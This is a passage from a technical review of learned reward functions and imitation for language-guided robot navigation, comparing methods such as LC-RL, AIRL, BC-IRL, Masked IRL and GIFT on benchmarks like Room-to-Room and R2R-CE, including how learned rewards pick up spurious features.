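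Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) report a more encouraging result from preferences in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start with a flawed handwritten reward and learn a correction to it. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its behavior and a reference policy's, and refit the correction to those preferences. They found that the final rewards reliably trained new policies across random seeds. As in LC-RL, a full round of policy training follows each change to the reward, so errors that a newly trained policy would exploit can show up. Their method also has an easier starting point than IRL, because much of the handwritten reward is already right.

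### No guidance away from the demonstrations

A reward can correctly identify the goal without helping the agent find it. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, illustrated this with a point moving on a flat surface toward a central goal, using four demonstrations that approached from different directions. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that tries to separate the task reward from shaping, learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low everywhere else. An agent that started between the arms of the X got no indication of which way to go.

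Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points that the demonstrations hadn't covered. After 5 million steps, the policies trained on AIRL's reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.53 from the goal. With exact maximum-entropy IRL, the closest match to LC-RL's training, the average was 0.36. Each average comes from three runs and is smaller than its standard error, so some runs probably went well and others badly.

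With three times as much training, AIRL's figure fell to 0.08. The agents eventually found the X by chance and followed it to the center. The reward therefore led them to the right place, but only after a lot of wandering.

A third method, guided cost learning, had a different problem. The policy trained alongside its reward reached the goal almost exactly, but a new policy trained on the same reward, from the same starting points, ended at a squared distance of 2.07 from the goal. Sapora and colleagues found the same failure in walking robots, a much more complex task.

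Szot and colleagues' own method, BC-IRL, chooses the reward by its effect on learning. In each round, the policy takes a training step on the current reward. BC-IRL then measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's and adjusts the reward so that the same kind of step would bring them closer. Because the policy explores as it trains, the reward has to be useful in states the demonstrator never visited. The learned reward rose smoothly toward the center from every direction, and new policies ended at a squared distance of 0.04 from it. BC-IRL also did best when an obstacle was in the way.

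This kind of guidance is harder to provide in a house. A fruit-bowl detector has the same weakness as the X, since it gives no guidance until a bowl is in view. A reward that measured the walking distance to the bowl would guide the agent much better, but it would have to account for walls and doors that the agent can't see.

One way around this is to keep the reward and learn a separate shaping term for it, which Sapora and colleagues do with an evolutionary search. They start from one potential function, make 64 slightly different versions, and train a new agent with each. They then shift the potential toward the versions whose agents learned fastest, and repeat this 300 times. They call the combination of this shaping and their improved rewards EvIL. With EvIL, the hopper and humanoid matched or exceeded the expert, and the ant scored thousands of points higher than with the original IRL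 reward.

The search takes 19,200 training runs per robot, even if most are short. Sapora and colleagues accept that in the real world it would probably use more resources than it saved. They intend it for cases where a simulator that needs few resources is available and the final training happens somewhere that needs more. The method measures learning speed by the learned reward, since the true one is unknown, so it can't correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

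They also tried a simpler kind of shaping that used the expert's value estimates as the potential. It helped the ant but slowed learning in the other three robots. They attribute the slowdown to the estimates being accurate only in states a skilled agent visits, while shaping matters most at the beginning, when the agent is in other states. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the value function in every state, which they could do only because they had the map.

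### When better search makes things worse

More or better search can help an agent that can't find the goal, but it can lead the agent to errors in the learned reward that a weaker search would have missed. McKinney and colleagues showed this in a small grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of the rooms. The policies that supplied the training clips mostly stayed in the correct room, so the reward network had little data about the other one. In some runs, the network gave a few squares in the wrong room a higher reward than any square in the correct room.

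McKinney and colleagues computed the new policies exactly, without trial and error. When the reward had a spurious peak in the other room, the new policy went straight to it. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return close to zero.

Averaging five reward networks solved the problem, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The networks gave similar outputs where they had training data, but their errors differed elsewhere, so the averaged reward had lower peaks. The ensemble made almost no difference to the policies trained alongside the reward, so evaluating only those policies would not have revealed its benefit.

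Exact planning and trial and error are therefore vulnerable to different errors in the reward. The small bump in the worked example trapped a learner but not a planner. A high peak in a distant room would attract a planner, while a weak learner might never reach it. LC-RL can correct such peaks during training, because its planner heads for them and the next update lowers them, but it makes no updates in a new house.

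In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 real ship voyages in the Canadian Arctic, then trained new agents on each frozen reward. One reward, learned with maximum-entropy IRL, gave a fixed weight to each of 20 features, such as ice thickness and position relative to the destination. At its best, an agent trained on this reward reached the destination in 38.5% of held-out voyages. With further training, its success rate fell to 17.5% because it learned to loiter in high-reward areas instead of going to the destination.

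Without the time limit, the worked example has the same weakness. A reward of 0.1 per step forever is worth $0.1 / (1 - 0.99) = 10$, more than the 8.2 for walking to the goal, so even a perfect planner would stay at the start.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also planned routes with the same maximum-entropy reward. These routes were closer to the real ones than those planned with any other reward, but in the plotted examples the ship never stopped at its destination. Two neural-network rewards showed the opposite pattern. Routes planned with them were 12 to 14 times too long, yet agents trained on them by trial and error reached about 59% of destinations. A reward that works well with a planner evidently may not work well with a learner, and vice versa.

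Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw a milder version of the decline. Longer training on their repaired rewards maintained or improved performance in simulations of road traffic and pandemic policy. In a third simulation, in which the agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, performance eventually deteriorated when training ran longer than it had during the repairs. So a reward that trains new policies reliably for a while can still fail if the agent optimizes it for longer.

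### Retrained agents against imitated policies

Sapora and colleagues compared their retrained agents with behavioral cloning under two kinds of change. In one, the simulator replaced 5% of the agent's actions with random ones, which could push the robot into positions the expert had never reached. In the other, they tested ten random variations of each robot's body. The ant's leg measurements could differ by more than a factor of two. The cloned policy had to act without further training, while the other agents trained in the changed environment on the frozen reward.

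The retrained agents beat the clone under both changes, and the evolved shaping term widened the gap. The clone's performance fell most with the altered bodies. This is good evidence that a well-built reward can be more useful than a copied policy when there is time to train, even if the agent has no model of the new dynamics. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra practice. But a clone can't practice without a reward, so making practice possible is part of the benefit of a learned reward.

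Szot and colleagues ran a closer comparison with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. The demonstrations covered target points in a cube with 0.2-meter sides, and the tests used larger cubes. For both BC-IRL and AIRL, they tested two policies. The first was trained alongside the reward and got no further training, while the second was a new policy trained on the frozen reward in the test setting. The table gives the percentage success rates for each cube size.

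| Method | What transfers | 0.25 m | 0.4 m | 0.55 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | Reward | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| BC-IRL | Policy | 94 | 70 | 48 |
| AIRL | Reward | 96 | 94 | 34 |
| AIRL | Policy | 89 | 57 | 38 |
| GAIL | Policy | 88 | 58 | 37 |
| Behavioral cloning | Policy | 86 | 56 | 35 |

In the 0.4-meter cube, both rewards did far better than any policy. In the 0.55-meter cube, where about 95% of the target points lie outside the original cube, AIRL's reward did no better than the clone, while BC-IRL's reward kept a large lead, 76% against 35%. Agents trained on either reward could practice, so practice alone doesn't explain that lead. It also mattered whether the reward was informative where the agent practiced. AIRL's agents might have caught up with more training, as they did on the flat surface.

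Neither study involves language or unfamiliar rooms. The arm moves through open space toward a point, so distance to the target is a good guide nearly everywhere. An agent looking for a fruit bowl behind two walls has a much harder search.

The Arctic results are weaker evidence about policies than they first appear. Agents trained from scratch on one of the neural-network rewards reached 59% of destinations, while the policy trained alongside that reward reached only 4%. But an agent that moved at random reached 9%, so the policy had failed to learn the task. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also trained several cloned policies, but they measured how well those policies predicted a ship's next move, not how often they reached a destination. The test ships were new, but the waters were the same and the features indicated where the destination was, which makes the search much easier than LC-RL's.

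In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to fill the gaps in demonstrations by pooling data from many agents who share an environment but have different preferences, such as commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently. One agent's records can then help recover another's reward in places the second agent never went. The recovered rewards transferred to changed environments with smaller losses than those of competing methods. But the method requires the new environment's dynamics to be known, so the result is comparable to LC-RL's 36.4% with a planner, not its 8.0% without one.

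## Human-written directions in photographed buildings

LC-RL's houses were computer models with a label on every pixel, and its commands came from a fixed grammar. Room-to-Room, a benchmark released in 2018, instead pairs panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, including homes, offices, churches and hotels, with directions that people wrote for routes through them. Zhou and Small used Room-to-Room to test inverse reinforcement learning, and believe they were the first to apply it to human-written instructions in a setting this realistic.

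The benchmark has 7,189 routes, each the shortest path between two points in a building. Three crowdworkers described each route for an imaginary robot, producing 21,567 instructions that average 29 words. Descriptions of the same route can differ a lot. For one route, the first worker mentioned a purple wall, the second green sofas, and the third a television and a room with a table.

The agent moves between fixed viewpoints. At each one it sees the full panorama, then either moves to one of up to 13 nearby viewpoints or stops. It succeeds if it stops less than 3 meters from the end of the route, regardless of the path it took.

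Training uses 14,025 instructions in 61 buildings. The "seen" validation set has 1,020 new instructions in those same buildings, and the "unseen" validation set has 2,349 instructions in 11 other buildings. The correct routes for the 18 test buildings are not public, so Zhou and Small's evidence on transfer comes from the 11 unseen validation buildings.

### Learning from wrong turns

Zhou and Small's base method is AIRL, which is related to GAIL, with the instruction as an extra input. Training still alternates between the policy and the classifier, and the reward is part of the classifier.

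This reward needs more information than LC-RL's. Whether "turn right after the fireplace" applies depends on whether the agent has already passed the fireplace, which the current view may not show. The reward therefore takes as input a summary of everything the agent has seen so far, along with the instruction and the action. The summary comes from a network that Zhou and Small trained by imitation and then held fixed, so the reward also relies on features learned by imitation.

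Their full method adds a network that does the reverse of navigation: given a route, it writes an instruction. It learns this from the same demonstrations, and it has a random element so that it can describe one route in several ways. Zhou and Small use it for goal relabeling, which means attaching a new instruction to an existing route:

1. For every demonstrated route, the network writes two extra instructions. The new pairs join the demonstrations.
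2. The agent tries to follow an instruction and takes some path, often a wrong one.
3. The network writes an instruction for the path the agent actually took. That pair becomes another positive example for the reward.
4. The agent practices on the new instruction as well. This produces another path, the network describes that one too, and the loop continues.

If the instruction leads to a bedroom and the agent ends up in a bathroom, the attempt has failed, but it is still a good demonstration of how to reach the bathroom.

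The parts of this procedure work only in combination. In the seen buildings, the base method succeeded 44.9% of the time and the full method 53.0%. Using only step 1 made almost no difference (45.0%). Giving the reward the relabeled paths without the other changes lowered success to 42.7%, because machine-written instructions then appeared only among the positive examples, so the classifier could recognize them and give a high reward whatever the agent did. Training the agent on machine-written instructions without training the reward on them did worse still, at 39.9%, which suggests that varied practice helps only if the reward can score it correctly.

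### Results in eleven new buildings

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over eight runs. The last column is success in unseen buildings divided by success in seen ones.

| Method | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 44.5 | 30.0 | 67% |
| LC-RL with sampling | 35.9 | 21.6 | 60% |
| AGILE | 23.1 | 25.3 | 110% |
| Base method | 44.9 | 30.8 | 69% |
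| Base method, relabeling for the policy only | 46.4 | 30.6 | 66% |
| Full method | 53.0 | 35.7 | 67% |
| Full method, then practice in the unseen buildings | – | 49.1 | – |

The base method beat cloning by 0.8 points in unseen buildings, which is less than the typical variation between runs, so learning a reward made no clear difference by itself. The full method beat cloning by 5.7 points, but both kept 67% of their success when the buildings changed. The full method follows directions better in both seen and unseen buildings, but there is no sign that it transfers better.

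It also had machine-written instructions to learn from, while the clone had only the human ones. Zhou and Small do not report testing the clone with the instructions from step 1 added to its training data. Those instructions alone did not improve the base method, so they might not have helped the clone either.

LC-RL, which learns a reward, scores 8.4 points below cloning here, but this version uses a different algorithm from the one that reached 36.4% in simulated houses with exact planning. Zhou and Small found exact planning impractical here, so they trained LC-RL by sampling, with the same adversarial method and policy optimizer as their own method. Their base method still differs mainly in that it can give more weight to the words that matter at each point on the route, so the 9-point gap between it and LC-RL mostly reflects network design.

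In every row except the last, Zhou and Small deployed a policy that had finished training in the 61 original buildings, and they did not use the learned reward in new buildings. These rows show whether training with a learned reward produces a policy that transfers better, not whether the reward itself transfers.

### Practice without human instructions

For the last row, Zhou and Small gave the agent access to the 11 unseen buildings, but no demonstrations or human instructions there. They call the procedure self-supervised learning, and it has four steps:

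1. Clone a second policy from the original demonstrations, this time without the instructions. It learns how routes generally run through buildings.
2. Let this policy walk 15,000 routes in the new buildings.
3. Have the instruction-writing network describe each route.
4. Treat the results as demonstrations, and continue training the reward and the main policy for another million steps.

Success rose from 35.7% to 49.1%, by far the largest improvement in the study. Practice on 5,000 routes was enough for most of the gain, raising success to 45.2%, while 20,000 routes gave 49.6%. The quality of the routes mattered much more than their number. When the agent chose its moves at random instead of using the second cloned policy, success was 27.4% after 5,000 routes, worse than with no practice, and only 34.7% after 15,000. The benefit of practice therefore depended on a policy that had itself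 transferred to the new buildings.

This is the closest the study comes to reoptimization, but the reward changed along with the policy. Testing the original claim would require freezing the reward learned in the 61 training buildings and training a policy against it in the other 11, and none of the rows shows results from such a test. The study also has no cloned policy trained on the same 15,000 routes and machine-written instructions, so the 13-point gain could come entirely from the extra data.

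Another result in the paper suggests that policies can benefit from such data without a learned reward. As an upper bound, Zhou and Small list a 2019 system by Tan, Yu and Bansal that also trains on machine-written instructions. It scored 64.5% in unseen buildings and 62.1% in seen ones. The higher score in unseen buildings suggests that the system practiced there. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the same system at 52% in unseen buildings, presumably without that practice.

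Zhou and Small reasonably object that such systems are given too much information during training. The systems can look up the best action in any position and have a complete map of the viewpoints. Zhou and Small consider access to the best action an even stronger assumption than access to the true reward.

Newer methods update a policy while it is in use. *Remember, Replay, Adapt* (2026) describes one that stores up to 300 past attempts, labeled as successes or failures, and replays a few of them at each update. The method needs no learned reward, but someone has to supply the labels.

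### More buildings and better pretraining

The 30.0% success rate for cloning is far below what policies now achieve. The improvement on the original Room-to-Room came largely from machine-written instructions. Wang and colleagues produced them in a loop they call a data flywheel:

1. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language model, which handles both images and text, on the human-written instructions. It then described about three million routes that had no instructions.
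2. They trained a navigation policy on the results, and afterwards on the human-written set.
3. The policy tried to follow each machine-written instruction. If it stayed close to the original route, they took this as a sign that the instruction was accurate and kept it.
4. The best instructions trained a better writer, which then replaced the rejected ones.

After three rounds they had 20 million instructions in 860 environments. Their policy succeeded in 86% of attempts in the unseen validation buildings and 85% in the test buildings, where people succeed 86% of the time. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports much lower rates, 77% and 74%, for a small policy with under 500 million parameters.

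The accuracy of the instructions mattered as much as their number. A policy trained only on 4.9 million older machine-written instructions from 800 environments succeeded 63.9% of the time. The same kind of policy trained only on the 14,000 human-written instructions succeeded 65.9% of the time.

Most current work uses R2R-CE, a harder version of the benchmark set in "continuous environments". The agent can no longer jump between viewpoints and has to move in small steps and turns, so it can get stuck on furniture. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports 1,839 unseen validation episodes in 11 buildings. The flywheel policy scored 65% on R2R-CE.

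In *Robostral Navigate*, Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) reached 77.4% with a single forward-facing camera. They fine-tuned a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to imitate 2.4 million simulated trajectories from 350,000 scenes, which brought it to 73.4%. Reinforcement learning on 35,000 tasks that the policy often failed then added 4 points. They argue that shortest-path demonstrations never show an agent looking around or recovering from a mistake, so the agent has to learn these skills by acting.

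The reward in that last stage was the true distance to the goal, which the simulator can measure. Rewards are clearly useful for training a navigation policy, but this one wasn't learned from language and wasn't used in the new buildings.

The imitation-only version succeeded 76.0% of the time in seen buildings and 73.4% in unseen ones, keeping 97% of its success rate. Zhou and Small's clone kept 67%. A policy trained on 350,000 scenes probably can't gain much by memorizing any one, so its success rate falls little in a new building.

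Two details slightly inflate the 77.4%. A pathfinder built into the simulator moved the agent between the points the policy chose, which removes some of the difficulty of continuous movement. Also, 77.4% was the highest score on the unseen validation set during the reinforcement learning run. Selecting a result this way is hard to avoid now, because the official test server closed in January 2026 and, according to *PoseVLN* (2026), the organizers recommend using the unseen validation set for comparisons.

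*PanoVLN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got almost the same result, 77.3%, from imitation alone. Its policy takes a full panorama as input and outputs the small steps and turns directly. It learns to predict the demonstrator's next 18 actions, and when navigating it carries out as many of them as it is confident about before taking in a new panorama. Predicting further ahead forces it to use parts of the panorama that matter only after the next turn.

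A version trained only on R2R-CE and a related dataset with longer instructions, both set in the original group of buildings, still reached 73.9%. Adding 98,000 trajectories from 800 other scenes raised that by just 3.4 points, so most of the improvement since Zhou and Small's clone doesn't require more buildings. It probably comes from the pretrained vision-language model, which has 4 billion parameters and could recognize sofas, hallways and fireplaces before it saw any navigation data. Pretraining isn't enough by itself, though, since several earlier systems with pretrained models and the same limited navigation data scored between 40% and 65%.

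Other developers report similar levels. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) gives 72.1% with panoramic views and 66.9% with one camera. *X-Nav Technical Report* (2026) puts Qwen-RobotNav's training data at 15.6 million samples. *HoloNav-0* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6%. More than half of its 2.8 million training samples came from DAgger, a procedure in which the learner acts and a teacher supplies the correct action for each situation the learner reaches. This covers situations that behavioral cloning misses, but it requires a teacher that knows the right action in every one.

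The highest scores come from a general-purpose model. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the simulator with two commands, one to look and one to move. The model used one camera and no map, had no fine-tuning for navigation, and succeeded on 81.3% of episodes. They tested it on a standard subset of 100 episodes, so the sampling error is about 4 points and its lead over the best trained policies is uncertain. They don't know what OpenAI trained the model on, and the benchmark has been public for years, so some of its routes or photographs may have been in the training data.

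When GPT-6 Astra failed, it usually ended up far from the goal. In each run, 10 to 13 of the failed attempts ended at least 5 meters away. In one case, the instruction led to a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas. The model found a fireplace and some pale seats and reported that it had arrived, but it was 14.5 meters from the goal.

None of these studies compares imitated policies with a learned reward. They also used far more data, larger models and more help from simulators than Zhou and Small did, so they can't show that policies would transfer better than rewards if both had equal resources. They do show, however, that imitated policies don't inherently transfer poorly to new buildings.

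### Directions and destinations

These policies also benefit from Room-to-Room's instructions, which describe the route because the people who wrote them had seen the whole path. An instruction like "Go to the fruit bowl" gives only the destination and leaves the agent to find a route. In LC-RL's tests, the planner got route information from a map rather than from the instruction.

If a route passes five junctions with three exits each, there are 243 possible routes, and a command that names only a distant destination may not indicate which one is right. With step-by-step directions, the agent has to match one phrase at a time to what it can see. If it chooses correctly at each junction 95% of the time, it completes the route 77% of the time, without knowing where the goal is in the building.

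Directions also make a policy easier to learn by imitation. The current view and an instruction like "turn left at the stairs" together nearly determine the action, which isn't true of a goal like "go to the fruit bowl". Stairs, hallways and left turns occur in most buildings, so what the policy learns in one building applies in the next.

Directions are harder to use with a learned reward than destinations are, because the reward depends on the agent's history as well as its current view. An exact planner would have to treat each history as a separate state. With three choices per move, six moves produce 729 possible histories from one starting point, and each further move triples that number.

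Several systems have attempted both kinds of task in buildings from the same Matterport3D collection of scans. The table compares their success rates in unseen buildings. The last column divides a standard score, success weighted by path length, by the success rate. It shows how direct the successful routes were on average, with 100% meaning that every one was the shortest possible. REVERIE and SOON are benchmarks whose instructions describe a target object. The last two rows are from Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedBrain*, who also list the Qwen-RobotNav scores.

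| System | Task | Success (%) | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flywheel policy | Directions (Room-to-Room) | 86 | 92% |
| Flywheel policy | Described object (REVERIE) | 60.4 | 75% |
| Flywheel policy | Described object (SOON) | 50.3 | 83% |
| Qwen-RobotNav | Directions (R2R-CE) | 72.1 | 92% |
| Qwen-RobotNav | Named type of object | 48.8 | 36% |
| EmbodiedBrain | Directions (R2R-CE) | 81.0 | 87% |
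| EmbodiedBrain | Named type of object | 51.6 | 36% |

Every system did much worse without directions. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as their rules for success, and EmbodiedBrain used a smaller model for object search than for directions. In a different collection of buildings, Qwen-RobotNav found 71.2% of the objects, about the same as its success rate with directions. But its successful routes there were only 46% direct, so the agent spent much of its time searching.

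Instruction length doesn't explain the difference. SOON's instructions average 44 words, more than Room-to-Room's, but they describe the object and its surroundings. Wang and colleagues also used a dataset with longer routes and English instructions of about 100 words, and PanoVLN did as well on it (78.0%) as on R2R-CE.

If directions replace a map, a map should add little for an agent that already has directions. EmbodiedBrain allows a rough check. Du and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra for directions, on the same 100 episodes as Dai and colleagues, but gave it an overhead map that grew as it explored and a controller that planned paths on the map. It succeeded 81.0% of the time with the map, compared with 81.3% without it. The two setups differ in more than the map, and 100 episodes could hide a difference of several points, but a large benefit from the map seems unlikely.

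A map helps more when the command only describes the target. Wang and colleagues compare their flywheel policy with RREx-Bot, an agent from 2023 that explores each building before it receives a command. On REVERIE, RREx-Bot's successful routes were 96% direct, compared with 75% for the flywheel policy, but their success rates were almost the same, at 61.0% and 60.4%. RREx-Bot is the older system, so the comparison may understate the value of exploring first. Still, RREx-Bot failed on nearly 40% of the commands in buildings it had already explored, which suggests that many failures come from picking the wrong object or place rather than from not finding the way.

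## When a learned reward misreads a new scene

A reward network learns what the goal looks like from a limited set of scenes, so unfamiliar scenes can mislead it, as they can a policy. Even reward regression, which is trained on the true reward, fell from 86.1% in training houses to 65.7% in new ones.

### A reward for not seeing the goal

One cause is that the learned reward relies on a feature that merely accompanied success in training. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found a clear case in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, using an 11-by-11 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal block that appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a network on an expert's moves to predict this reward from the pictures before and after each move. As in reward regression, the network was given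 the true rewards to learn from.

The network's predictions closely matched the true reward, but it had learned a different rule. Michaud and colleagues measured how much its output changed when each pixel changed slightly, and found that almost only the second picture, showing the scene after the move, mattered. The true reward also depends on the first picture, which shows the goal block before the agent hides it by standing on it. They guessed that the network was outputting 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if none was. In training, this rule always agrees with the true one.

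Handmade pictures confirmed the guess. The network output a value close to 1 when the grid contained no goal, and close to 0 when there were blocks in both corners and the agent stood on one of them. For a grid full of goal blocks, it output a large negative number.

Michaud and colleagues then used the learned reward to train new agents in a grid that always had two goals. The learned reward was now about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, while the true reward was 1 on a goal and 0 elsewhere. Yet these agents did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, and the best policy depends only on such comparisons.

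The same reward would fail in a grid containing an object that deleted every goal block when the agent touched it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

The Atari game Seaquest gave another mixed result. The reward network relied mainly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. Removing the display made the network's output much noisier, but an agent trained on it still earned 540 points, 58% of what an agent trained on the true reward earned on the same screen. With the display present, the agent earned 712 points, or 41%. Removing the network's main cue therefore didn't make the learned reward less useful relative to the true one, although these are single figures with no measure of spread.

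*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that closely matched the true reward on the training data but produced bad behavior when an agent optimized them. Irrelevant input features made this more likely. So a reward's accuracy on a set of examples, old or new, doesn't reliably predict how an agent trained on it will behave.

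### Larger models and other wordings

Pretrained vision-language models can now act as reward functions by scoring a video of a robot against an instruction. They were trained on far broader data than LC-RL's network, but *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 of them and found that their accuracy still varied widely between scenes and between robots.

A learned reward can also change with the wording of the goal. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests this by pairing 2,390 fixed robot trajectories with 21,673 paraphrases of their goals. A model can score a trajectory as a success under one wording and a failure under another with the same meaning. Models trained to score robots were more consistent than many larger general-purpose ones. LC-RL's tests couldn't have revealed this problem, because its commands all came from one fixed grammar.

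Language can also help identify the right feature. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward based on redness fits these choices perfectly but scores the wrong box higher when the colors are swapped. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", training can tie the preference to size. Under shifts of this kind, their method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the methods it was compared with.

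### Masking what the instruction leaves out

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), from a different group, applies a similar idea to demonstrations and compares the result directly with LC-RL. A robot arm has to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The reward network receives 19 numbers instead of images: the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table.

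For each instruction, the language model GPT-4o receives a description of these numbers and returns a mask, a list with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each of the others. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has 1s for the positions of the hand and the laptop and 0s for the other 13 numbers.

The simplest way to use the mask would be to set the irrelevant numbers to zero before the reward network receives them. But if GPT-4o wrongly dropped the laptop's position, the network could never learn to avoid the laptop. Masked IRL instead adds a penalty, the masking loss, to the usual maximum-entropy objective:

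$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_{j} \left(1 - m^{(j)}\right) \left| r_\theta(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r_\theta(s \mid \ell) \right|\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $m^{(j)}$ is the mask's entry for the $j$-th number, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to that number alone. The penalty grows whenever noise in an irrelevant number changes the reward.

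If the laptop always sits next to the person in the demonstrations, a reward for keeping away from the person explains the robot's path about as well as a reward for keeping away from the laptop. Adding noise to the person's position changes only the first reward, so training favors the second. If the mask is wrong, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty.

People often give instructions that are too vague to make a mask from, such as "stay away", which doesn't specify what to avoid. Hwang and colleagues therefore give GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same endpoints, and ask it for a clearer command that would explain why the paths differ. If the demonstrated path rises well above the table, GPT-5 should answer "stay away from the table". GPT-4o then makes a mask from the clarified command. If several readings fit, GPT-5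 returns all of them, and each becomes an extra training example.

The test covered six simple preferences, using commands that left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's answers included the right command 76.4% of the time. The table shows the precision and recall of the resulting masks. Precision is the share of kept numbers that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that were kept.

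| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Clarifying the instructions mostly removed irrelevant numbers from what the mask kept. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers it kept were irrelevant, and the masking loss does nothing to stop the learned reward from using them spuriously.

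On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL with ambiguous instructions. The win rate is how often the learned reward picks the better of two trajectories, so guessing would give 50%. The comparison somewhat favors Masked IRL, because GPT-5 answered in five rounds and the training used the most accurate round. A user without the right answers couldn't select that round.

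### How far the masked rewards carried over

For the main simulation, Hwang and colleagues defined preferences over five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. Each feature can be something to seek, something to avoid, or irrelevant, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ preferences, excluding the case where all five are irrelevant. They trained on 40 preferences with up to 10 demonstrations each and tested on new trajectories with the objects in new positions.

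Masked IRL matched LC-RL or beat it by up to 15% throughout. LC-RL needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach the same win rate. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, while the masking loss worked despite GPT-4o's mistakes.

In the simulated test on 30 new preferences, every method first received further training on demonstrations of those preferences, so the test doesn't strictly measure performance on unseen instructions. An earlier workshop paper, *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu), comes closer. It trained on 193 instructions and tested on 49 others that no reward model had been trained on. The masked version again won at every amount of data from 1 to 10 demonstrations per preference. When the test instructions were ambiguous and came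 with one clarifying demonstration, its win rate was only 63.1%.

The real-robot test also used new preferences without further training. Two experts guided a robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, covering 50 preferences and 12 arrangements of the objects. To see what behavior each reward would lead to, Hwang and colleagues used it to choose a trajectory from a fixed test set. They then measured regret, or how much worse the chosen trajectory was than the best one available under the true reward. With GPT-4o's masks, regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's, and with perfect masks it was 59.4% lower.

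Choosing from a fixed set tests a reward much less severely than reoptimization, which can lead the agent to spurious peaks in the reward like those McKinney and colleagues found. The scene also always contained the same three things, and the robot never had to find them in an image. Masked IRL is good evidence that a reward can ignore irrelevant information when the objects move or the instruction changes, but it provides little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar rooms.

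Hwang and colleagues compared Masked IRL with LC-RL and with zeroed-out inputs, all of which learn rewards. They didn't test a cloned policy, with or without a mask, so their results also give no direct evidence about policies.

### New objects in old roles

Masked IRL can't handle an object that was absent from training. If a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the robot might later have to choose between molding clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the learned reward unchanged and translate the new scene into terms it already covers:

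1. GPT-4o compares the person's demonstrations with default trajectories and infers an intent, such as "pack art supplies".
2. In the new scene, GPT-4o matches each object to a training object that plays the same role under that intent, or labels it a distractor. Here it matches the clay to the paintbrush and labels the toothbrush a distractor.
3. The frozen reward scores each possible trajectory as if the clay were a paintbrush. The positions of the objects and the robot stay as they are.

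The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between the robot's hand and an object, with weights learned by maximum-entropy IRL.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping items away from a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, and the test objects for each task didn't appear in its training scenes. They compared GIFT with three other ways of matching objects: by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, and by asking GPT-4o for matches without the inferred intent.

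GIFT had the highest win rate on every task. It led the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks, where the right match depends most on the purpose, and by 7% on the other two. In a test on a real robot arm where the intent was to pack art supplies, GIFT picked the molding clay. Matching by appearance picked the dish scrubber, matching by description picked the toothbrush, and GPT-4o without the intent picked a salt shaker. When the intent was to pack reading material instead, GIFT packed a notebook and left out the art supplies.

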